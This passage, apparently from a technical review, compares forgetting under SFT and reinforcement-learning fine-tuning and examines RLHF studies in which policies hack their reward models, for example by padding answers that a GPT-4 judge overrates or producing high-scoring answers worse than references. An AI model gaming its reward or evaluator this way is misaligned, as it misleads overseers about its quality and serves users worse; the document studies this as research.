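The second measure is the difference in length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. The total log probability rises by 3 for the preferred answer and by 1 for the rejected one, so the DPO loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

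Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into buckets by each measure and trained on one bucket at a time. For the reference margin, the average loss on general benchmarks rose from 0.08 in the bucket with the smallest margins to 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 in the next three. Length predicted forgetting less reliably, with losses of 0.38, 0.82, 1.77 and 1.35. The third measure, how much vocabulary a pair shares with general training data, did not clearly predict forgetting (0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84). It better predicted how much the model learned about people's preferences, which fell from 3.8 points in the first bucket to 2.6 in the fourth. These forgetting figures don't support the team's argument that shared vocabulary makes new updates interfere with old skills.

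## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

InstructGPT's drops in benchmark scores can't show whether SFT or PPO causes more forgetting, because the two stages started from different models. A fairer test is to train copies of one model on the same new task, one with each method, and then compare how well they keep their other abilities. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and found that models kept far more of their earlier abilities with reinforcement learning than with SFT, though the teams disagree about why.

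### One task taught in two ways

In *RL's Razor* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, instruction following and coding.

For the reinforcement learning they used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Within a group of G responses to one prompt, response i gets the advantage

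$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and gave each a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. They used no KL penalty.

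For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. Because a model forgets little under gentle SFT but also learns little, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell under SFT. The SFT trade-off was worst for maths, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores. A larger model didn't help on chemistry, where the SFT trade-off was much the same at 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested for forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

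This comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text, because SFT trains the model to imitate another model's text while reinforcement learning uses the model's own. R1's long chains of reasoning may be very different from Qwen's usual answers, which could be why maths suffered most. The damage might therefore come from learning from another model's text rather than from imitation itself, as the team's later experiments also suggest.

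### Drift on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best they found was

$$E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\; \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the base model is the one before fine-tuning. This direction, KL(base ‖ tuned), picks up responses that the tuned model has stopped giving, whereas the RLHF penalty uses KL(tuned ‖ base). Measuring either on the new task requires no data from old tasks. That is convenient, since nobody has a full list of what a language model can do.

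The team built a toy task because repeating language-model runs hundreds of times would have cost too much. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so any even label is correct for a picture of a 4. The team first trained the network on both this task and recognising pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and tracked how well it still recognised the clothing.

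The toy task has many equally accurate solutions, and some are much further from the base model than others. Suppose that for an even digit, the base model gives each of the five even labels 18% and each odd label 2%. One way to reach 99% accuracy is to give each even label 19.8%. Another is to give "0" 98.6% and the other four even labels 0.1% each, as a network would learn from a teacher who always answered "0". In both cases each odd label gets 0.2%. KL(base ‖ tuned) is 0.14 nats for the first solution and 3.66 for the second, and KL(tuned ‖ base) is 0.07 and 1.63 respectively.

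Across the toy runs, a quadratic curve in KL(base ‖ tuned) fit forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning and SFT with two different sets of labels all fell on the same curve. KL(tuned ‖ base) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(base ‖ tuned) was 0.71, and the team attributes the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

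Reinforcement learning and SFT differ in ways other than KL, so a good fit doesn't prove that KL explains the forgetting. The team therefore calculated, for each image, the perfectly accurate distribution over labels that was closest to the base model. They ran SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution, and the network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. These results suggest that imitation is safe in this setting if the examples are close to what the model would have produced.

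(Strictly, the oracle's definition breaks down. It minimises KL(base ‖ tuned), which is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy if the base model gives wrong labels some probability. The natural repair is to drop the wrong labels and scale up the rest in proportion, which turns each 18% into 20%.)

### Why on-policy training stays close

A short argument explains why a policy that learns from its own successes should stay near its starting point. Let S be the set of correct responses to a prompt, and p(S) the base model's chance of producing one. For any policy q that always answers correctly,

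$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid S)$ is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The last term is the same for every q, so this filtered distribution is the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base model. We can draw from it by sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct answers, which is roughly what reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 does.

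Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the closest accurate policy that the network can represent, but they acknowledge that the proof needs conditions neural networks don't generally meet. The proof concerns KL(tuned ‖ base), whereas their predictor is KL(base ‖ tuned). This mismatch is less serious than it looks because, at any given accuracy, keeping the correct answers in their original proportions, and the remaining wrong ones in theirs, minimises both.

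The equation also sets a minimum distance that a model must move to solve a task every time. A model that already solves the task 25% of the time must move at least log 4, or 1.4 nats, and one that starts at 1% must move at least 4.6 nats. On-policy training therefore can't find a nearby solution if the model rarely solves the task at the start.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Retaining by Doing*, using a simulation that represents skills as bell curves. The policy had an old curve, which it was supposed to keep, and a second curve, which it had to move to a new position. SFT minimised KL(ideal ‖ policy) and reinforcement learning minimised KL(policy ‖ ideal), so both measured the policy's distance from the ideal, not from the base model. SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely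 intact. When the new position was further away, reinforcement learning began to damage the old curve as well. When the policy had only one curve, which had to leave the old skill to reach the new one, reinforcement learning lost slightly more overlap than SFT (0.70 against 0.64).

### The model's own samples or its mistakes

Song Lai and colleagues had also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), but they explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe their explanation as crediting negative examples, since GRPO trains the model to make wrong answers less likely and SFT never does. Chen and colleagues describe it as implicit regularisation from how the algorithm estimates advantages. The two descriptions are compatible because the advantage formula turns wrong answers into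 negative examples. The formula also gives no update on prompts where every answer gets the same reward, whereas SFT keeps updating on examples the model has already learned.

To separate on-policy sampling from negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on chemistry with four objectives:

| | Correct and wrong answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own current samples | GRPO | 1–0 REINFORCE |
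| A fixed dataset | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and ignores a wrong one. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, both from a fixed dataset. GRPO and SimPO both learn from wrong answers, but GRPO behaved much like 1–0 REINFORCE, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL. This is good evidence that on-policy sampling, rather than negative examples, protects old abilities, though it comes from a single task. SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns from a fixed set of its own mistakes.

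Chen and colleagues tested the rival account on more tasks. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle using given numbers. They measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks and on school-competition maths and two safety datasets. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

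They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate. When the two larger models were trained this way on general knowledge or Countdown, their scores on other tasks didn't fall, whereas SFT lowered those scores by 15 to 39 points. However, the models often learned less with REINFORCE, which may partly explain why they didn't forget. Llama's Countdown accuracy, for example, rose by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 under GRPO.

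The results are less clear for instruction following, where both models gained less with REINFORCE than with GRPO and lost more on other tasks (7.7 points against 3.4 for Llama, and 2.9 against 0.2 for Qwen). Per point gained, Qwen also lost more with REINFORCE than with SFT (about 0.5 points against 0.2). Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main cause of the difference between RL and SFT, and most of their results fit that, but Lai's account may still explain part of it.

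### Where the correlation weakens

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL(base ‖ tuned) predicts forgetting in their runs. They added a third method, Self-SFT, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, collected once before training. Each cell gives the KL on the new task, followed by the points lost on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
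| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

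Shenfeld's 0.71 is a share of variance explained, while Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52. Squaring that correlation gives a comparable share of 0.27.

Pooling the tasks explains much of the gap, because KL values are far larger for Countdown than for the other tasks, yet the losses are similar. Calculated from the table for each task separately, the correlations are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two, with only six points per task. These correlations come mostly from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. KL poorly predicts whether SFT or Self-SFT forgets more, since the run with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows.

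The Self-SFT results fit the theory poorly. The base model's own correct answers are samples from the closest accurate policy, so imitating them should do little harm. Yet the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge this way. Its KL of 39.3, almost ten times GRPO's, indicates that training didn't end near the closest accurate policy. The model may have overfit, since it trained twice on at most five answers per prompt. The toy task has only ten labels, so a network can match the whole distribution much more easily.

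When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT on those answers matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no extra forgetting. Generating answers once per epoch takes less compute than generating them at every step, as GRPO does.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the model's internal circuits before and after training. They trained the same Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues on science questions, first with SFT and then with further reinforcement learning. They identified each circuit, the set of attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that the answers depended on, by swapping in activations from altered questions. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. About 52% of them were still in the circuit after SFT, and about 68% after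 reinforcement learning.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL from the base model was larger than the SFT model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL may not reliably predict forgetting. But they measured KL on the benchmarks for old abilities, so their result doesn't directly test a claim about KL on the new task. The circuit is also for science questions, the new task, and it's unclear how much its heads matter for the old tasks. The study used one model and one training sequence, so it gives some reason to doubt the claim about KL but doesn't refute it.

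### Five tasks in sequence

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. Lai's experiments, for example, used datasets two to seven years older than the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues chose five datasets from 2025 that combine text with images, covering medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models on these datasets in sequence, without returning to earlier tasks.

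The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column shows its average accuracy on the five tasks, with each task measured immediately after training on it. The second shows its average accuracy on all five at the end of training.

| Method | After each task | At the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
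| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO, the team's own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

In this study, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT but didn't prevent it. GRPO lost about half as much as SFT. General abilities also declined less with GRPO. The model's average on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

Luo and colleagues also say that GRPO's KL penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. Their 2-billion-parameter model supports this: the penalty cut accuracy after each task by 7 points and final accuracy by 2. In the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the penalty raised final accuracy by almost 4 points while reducing learning by less than 1 point. They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credited the penalty for the low forgetting, although Shenfeld's runs had no penalty.

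Their explanation for the penalty's weakness is that it covers the wrong prompts. They prove a bound on how much performance on an old task can change:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}} - \eta_{\text{new}}| \le B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

The left-hand side is the change in average reward on the old task. B is the range of that task's reward, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. $\bar D$ is the mean KL(old policy ‖ new policy) per token, measured on responses the old policy generates to the old task's prompts.

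The proof has three steps. First, if the reward lies within a range of width B, its average can change by at most B times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between whole responses. Third, this KL divergence is the sum of the KL at each token, which equals H times $\bar D$.

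With B = 1, H = 200 and $\bar D$ = 0.001 nats per token, the bound is √0.1, or about 0.32, which allows a loss of up to 32 points of accuracy. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points at this length, $\bar D$ would have to be at most 0.000025. For responses of 2,000 tokens, a drift of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which allows any loss of accuracy. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a policy can also drift far on old tasks without losing accuracy, as the reinforcement learning model in the circuit study apparently did.

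GRPO's penalty differs from $\bar D$ because it measures KL(new policy ‖ old policy) and uses the new task's prompts. An example shows why the choice of prompts matters. Suppose a model answers each prompt with yes or no, and one shared weight affects the old task ten times as strongly as the new one. Training changes this weight, raising the log odds of "yes" by 0.2 on a new-task prompt and lowering the log odds of the correct answer by 2 on an old-task prompt. If the probability of "yes" on the new-task prompt started at 50%, the penalty is only 0.005 nats. On the old task, accuracy falls from 90% to 55%, and KL(old ‖ new) is 0.29 nats. The bound for this case is 0.38, slightly more than the actual accuracy loss of 0.35.

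This may also reconcile the bound with Shenfeld's results. In the example, drift on the old task is about 60 times the drift on the new one because of how the two tasks share the weight. If that ratio is similar across methods of learning a given task, KL on the new task will rank the methods correctly. A different new task has a different ratio, so the same KL can come with a very different loss. Chen's figures fit this pattern, with correlations that are strong within each task but weak when the tasks are pooled. Luo and colleagues also accept new-task KL as a proxy only when the old and new prompts are similar enough.

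Their remedy, continual policy optimisation (CPO), needs no old data. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most, assumes these matter most for that task, and penalises further changes to them. The choice of weights matters, because protecting a random set of the same size in the 4-billion-parameter model left final accuracy at 56.2%, hardly above GSPO's 55.9%. The form of the penalty matters too, because penalising squared instead of absolute changes gave only 57.4%. CPO worked less well in the 2-billion-parameter model, where it still lost 11.5 points between training and the end of the sequence.

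### From verifiable rewards to a learned reward model

Most of these studies use GRPO or a similar algorithm with verifiable rewards, so extending their results to PPO with a learned reward is an inference. PPO should share the main advantage because it also learns from its own samples. But a learned reward, unlike a verifiable one, rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score.

Each round of the idealised procedure behind Shenfeld's theorem multiplies the probability of every response by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A nine times as often as correct answer B. If both earn a reward of 1, the ratio stays at nine to one however long training continues. But if a reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.1, the odds of B over A grow by 10% per round, and after 50 rounds B has 93% of the probability. The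 policy therefore keeps drifting even after it has stopped making mistakes. A KL penalty can stop this drift, but it applies only to the training prompts.

The earlier results with learned rewards are less encouraging. Lin and colleagues' model lost reading comprehension and translation ability even though it learned from its own responses, and the largest InstructGPT model mostly scored lower after plain PPO than after SFT. Neither study was a controlled comparison of PPO and SFT, but the results are reason not to assume that PPO protects old abilities as well as GRPO did in Shenfeld's experiments.

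### Erased or suppressed?

All these comparisons count a lower benchmark score as forgetting, although the skill may still be in the network. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between a lower score and a lost skill in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using only SFT. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text containing only some of these expansions (half of them in the main experiment).

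The models soon stopped writing the missing expressions, whose share of the output fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But when such an expression appeared in the prompt, the models still treated it as equivalent to its synonyms. This understanding also faded, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The two losses also responded differently to the learning rate. Cutting it to a third made suppression take about three times as long but erasure about nine times as long. The distance covered by steps in a consistent direction is proportional to the number of steps, but random steps partly cancel, so their distance grows only with the square root of the number. Luo, Lee and colleagues therefore attribute suppression to the new data moving the weights in a consistent direction, and erasure to accumulated noise in the updates. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values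 delayed or prevented erasure without slowing suppression.

They found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English. The model stopped writing French well before its internal representations of French began to deteriorate, which happened after about 100 steps. Until then, renewed training on French restored the language at once, but afterwards the model relearned it much less readily. In code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they saw the same separation only in limited cases.

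Some of the losses Chen and colleagues measured look like suppression. After SFT on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary chat requests, fell from 41.6% to 0%. Two passes over puzzles built from 10,000 prompts seem too little training to erase the model's ability to hold a conversation. It more likely began to treat every request as a puzzle, though settling the question would require briefly retraining it on chat.

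Other evidence suggests that SFT changes the network more deeply than reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. But a representation can change without losing information, so this doesn't prove erasure either.

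None of these studies measured whether reinforcement learning gradually erodes skills that the reward does not discourage. Its updates are also noisy, so this could in principle happen over a long run. Shenfeld and colleagues found that many of the updates are so small that bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, rounds them away, which may offer some accidental protection.

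## A 176-billion-parameter run in which both failures appeared

Few of the studies described so far tested the same PPO run for both reward hacking and forgetting. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2023), from Tencent, was an early exception. The team trained a 176-billion-parameter policy whose reward rose while its win rate against the SFT model fell. The policy also did worse than the SFT model on examples similar to its SFT training data. The team proposed a separate cause and remedy for each failure, but most of the apparent forgetting disappeared when they changed only the reward.

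The policy was BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, and the reward model was its 7-billion-parameter version. For the comparisons, annotators wrote prompts covering a range of tasks (61 in all) and ranked five answers from the SFT model to each prompt. PPO then ran for 100 steps with a batch size of 256, on prompts from two public datasets.

The main test set held 2,623 other prompts from the same two datasets. To measure forgetting, the team set aside 1,704 examples from the SFT test data as the "forget test set". GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the SFT model's. Because PPO started from that SFT model, these comparisons isolate the effect of PPO, unlike InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

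### Scores on different scales

Peng and colleagues blame reward hacking on a reward model that scores different tasks on different scales. Its scores for code generation and question answering had clearly different distributions, though they expected them to be similar. They argue that the policy may then answer ordinary questions in the style of its code answers, because that style scores higher.

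Different score levels are expected, because the pairwise loss doesn't fix the zero point for each prompt, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. A reward model could therefore score code answers around 4 and answers to questions around 0 without increasing its loss. Peng's annotators ranked answers to one prompt at a time. Comparing answers to different prompts would put these scores on a common scale, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons.

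Adding the same offset to the reward for every answer to a prompt does not favor one answer over another. In the formula for the optimal policy, the offset multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. In PPO, an accurate value model predicts 4 for code and 0 for questions, so the offset cancels in the advantage.

A wrong value prediction mostly adds noise to the updates. Suppose a good and a bad answer to a question are equally likely and score 1 and −1. If the value model correctly predicts 0, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the update favours the good answer by the same amount whichever one the policy samples. If the value model instead doesn't distinguish between tasks and predicts 2 for all of them, the advantages become −1 and −3. Sampling the good answer then makes it less likely, while sampling the bad one favours the good answer three times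 as strongly as before. The average update is the same, but half of the updates now favour the bad answer.

That could easily destabilise a run of only 100 steps, but Peng and colleagues report no measurements of the value model's error. Training software often includes precautions against this. *OpenRLHF* (2024), for example, freezes the policy at first to give the value model time to adjust. *TPPO* (2026) finds that PPO's value models don't reliably track how the chance of success changes within an answer, even with continued training. A value model with this fault could still predict each task's average score correctly.

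Normalising all rewards together does not remove the offset between tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reward centring, which subtracts one running mean from every reward, as a remedy. If the tasks were equally common, this would turn averages of 4 and 0 into 2 and −2, which are still 4 apart. Peng's team tried normalising with a moving average, and training was still unstable. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an offset they share cancels exactly.

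An offset can lead to hacking only if a response to one task can get the score level of another. Suppose the reward model raises the score of any text containing code. An answer to a history question might then get 3 for including a pointless program, while ordinary answers get 0. The extra 3 points don't cancel in either PPO or GRPO, because only some answers to the prompt get them. The comparisons would rarely have corrected this mistake, since the SFT model presumably rarely answered history questions with code.

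Peng and colleagues may have meant this, but they don't report how often it happened. This fault also differs from unequal averages, because a reward model could give both tasks the same average score and still overrate code in a history answer.

Subtracting an expected score doesn't remove differences in spread between tasks. If two equally likely answers are one point apart, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%. If they are three points apart, it gives the better one 95%. The same β therefore allows more drift on tasks where scores are widely spread, which may be appropriate if raters have clearer preferences on those tasks.

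### The Advantage Model

Peng and colleagues replaced the reward model with an Advantage Model, which estimates how much better a response is than the current policy's average response to the same prompt:

$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - E_{y'\sim\pi}\, r(x,y')$$

Averaging over every possible response is impossible, so the model learns to predict the average. Its full formula also includes probability ratios to correct for comparisons collected from other policies. Training minimises

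$$-E\big[\log\sigma(a_w - a_l) + \log\sigma(m - a_w) + \log\sigma(m + a_l)\big]$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and m is a margin that the team set to 2.5. The term containing both scores is the usual pairwise loss. The other terms form what the team calls the bounding loss, which grows quickly once the preferred response scores above 2.5 or the rejected one below −2.5.

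The bounding loss removes arbitrary offsets from the scores. For a given gap between two scores, the loss is lowest when they are equally far from zero on opposite sides. A pair scored 5 and 3 has a bounding loss of 2.58, and shifting the scores to 1 and −1 lowers it to 0.40 without changing the gap. Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar term to make their ensemble members' scores comparable.

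It also shrinks the gap between the scores. If raters always prefer the same response, the ordinary pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With the bounding loss added, the total for a centred pair is lowest when

$$a_w - a_l = \frac{2m}{3} \approx 1.67$$

which corresponds to a predicted preference of 84%.

This shrinkage may explain why the Advantage Model's scores were better calibrated than those of the plain reward model, which tended to be overconfident. On the team's own comparisons, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 5.35 to 3.83 percentage points with the Advantage Model, while accuracy hardly changed (74.75% to 75.28%). The average scores for different tasks also moved closer together.

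The margin applies only to comparisons seen in training, so unusual text produced during PPO could still score far above 2.5. A bounded reward, such as the one in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, caps the score of every response.

The Advantage Model changes both the offsets and the size of the rewards. If the team kept β the same, smaller rewards would have made the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Subtracting each prompt's average from the plain reward model's scores would have tested the offset explanation alone, but Peng and colleagues don't report such a run.

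### Selective rehearsal

They blame forgetting on further PPO training on examples that the SFT model already handled well. In their remedy, selective rehearsal, the initial policy first answers the PPO training prompts. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, then converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and the k-means algorithm groups similar prompts. Ideally, algebra problems go in one group and requests for help with a CV in another. From each group, the team keeps the responses with the highest Advantage Model scores.

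During PPO, the policy also learns to imitate this collection, $D_R$:

$$\text{PPO objective} + \gamma\, E_{(x,y)\sim D_R} \log\pi(y\mid x)$$

with γ set to 0.01. (The paper's printed formula omits the logarithm, but its text calls the term a negative log-likelihood loss.) The number of clusters made little difference, changing the average test reward by roughly 0.05 points.

The method resembles PPO-ptx but replays the policy's own earlier answers instead of pretraining text. Grouping the prompts keeps a common type from filling the collection. However, all the answers respond to PPO training prompts, so the method doesn't directly protect skills that those prompts don't exercise. The KL penalty has the same limitation, and Peng and colleagues describe rehearsal as a way to strengthen that penalty on important examples. They suggest that developers could add examples of specific skills,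 such as solving maths problems.

### How much each change helped

The table gives the results of GPT-4's comparisons with the SFT model.

| | Main set: wins | Losses | Ties | Forget set: wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 12.72% | 12.62% | 74.66% | 16.87% | 29.28% | 53.84% |
| Advantage Model | 14.87% | 10.38% | 74.74% | 9.70% | 8.44% | 81.86% |
| Advantage Model with rehearsal | 15.78% | 9.77% | 74.45% | 10.30% | 7.95% | 81.75% |

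On the forget set, the policy trained with the plain reward model lost to the SFT model far more often than it won. Switching to the Advantage Model cut the loss rate by 20.8 percentage points, or about 355 of the 1,704 examples. Adding rehearsal cut it by another 0.5 points, or about eight examples, which is well within sampling error.

These results weaken the team's explanation of forgetting. The Advantage Model run also used PPO on prompts the SFT model already handled well, yet it won slightly more often than it lost on the forget set. Training on such prompts therefore can't cause the losses without some other fault, such as a poor reward or too much drift. The losses may not have been forgetting in the strict sense, because a policy that has learned an exploit may also use it on familiar prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking contributed to the drop.

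The team never combined rehearsal with the plain reward model, so the results don't show that rehearsal is ineffective. With the Advantage Model, the policy lost only 8.44% of comparisons before rehearsal was added, which left few losses to prevent. Rehearsal might have prevented many of the losses in the plain run.

The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy but led to very different policies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) similarly reports that a reward model stopped after 200 training steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data, but that PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step model.

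### Did the policy simply move less?

The Advantage Model may have reduced losses simply by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model. Ties on the forget set rose from 53.84% to 81.86%, and wins fell along with losses. The plain policy lost 63% of the comparisons in which GPT-4 picked a winner. If the Advantage Model policy had lost such comparisons at the same rate, its overall loss rate would have been 11.5%. By this rough calculation, the increase in ties accounts for about 18 points of the 21-point drop in losses.

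The results on the main test set are some evidence against this explanation. The policy's lead over the SFT model grew from 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points there, while ties stayed almost the same. If less drift were the only change, ties should have increased there as well. The Advantage Model therefore probably provided a better reward. Still, a policy can drift by very different amounts on training prompts and on older tasks, so reduced drift could still explain most of the improvement on the forget set.

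Measuring KL on both test sets would help settle this, but Peng and colleagues report no KL values. Ties are a poor substitute, since two very different answers can be equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends tracking KL, answer length and perplexity. In its runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, all three changed markedly when rewards stopped matching the judgements of people and GPT-4. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured KL every 50 steps and also reported win rates according to a gold reward model. Similar records from Peng's runs would let readers compare policies that had drifted equally far.

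GPT-4 was also the only judge of the policies' answers, and it can reward padding. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a policy with PPO to write as many words as possible. GPT-4 gave the policy 67.5% on chat questions, against a 50% baseline for the SFT model, although the policy's gold reward had fallen sharply. Peng and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so a similar bias may have affected their results.

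### Later tests for both failures

Kim and Seo also tested their policies for lost abilities. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters for up to 5,000 PPO steps, using hand-written rewards instead of a learned one. The gold reward came from Starling-34B, a large open reward model. Rewarding length alone raised the gold reward for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it for the rest of training. This may explain why a length-only reward worked well for Singhal and colleagues, whose runs lasted at most 400 steps.

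Kim and Seo measured the alignment tax on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks presented without examples. Its score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, in the same order. For the win rates below, GPT-4 judged responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat requests.

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Language-task score |
|---|---|---|
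| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length, with a penalty for repetition | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| The same, plus relevance to the question | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Separate rewards for open and closed questions | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| The same, with question types assigned at random | 34.8% | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| Starling-34B, the gold reward model | 44.0% | 17.3 |

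Using separate rewards for open and closed questions worked best for keeping old abilities. On open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, the policy earned reward for long, relevant answers without repetition. On closed questions, such as how many films a series has, it earned reward for matching a reference answer. Kim and Seo also had to deal with scores that differed between tasks, so they put both rewards on the same scale to keep training stable. Assigning question types at random lowered the language-task score from 34.9 to 28.4, which suggests that matching the reward to the question helped preserve performance.

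The Starling result shows that benchmark scores can fall without reward hacking, at least by this experiment's standard. The policy was trained directly on the gold reward, so there was no gap between proxy and gold for it to exploit. It had the highest win rate in the table, but its language-task score fell by half. So a better chat reward does not guarantee that a policy will keep its other abilities.

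Much of this drop may be suppression, because extra words around a correct answer lower its ROUGE-L score, as they do the F1 scores in the InstructGPT tests. Kim and Seo didn't check whether examples in the prompt or brief retraining would restore the scores.

A much larger study by ByteDance offers indirect evidence about Peng's explanation of forgetting. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO. The generative reward model compared each answer with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant they were equally good. About 90% of the newly collected prompts scored above 0.5. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were hacked and worse than the references, and that hacking became more common and more severe as scores rose.

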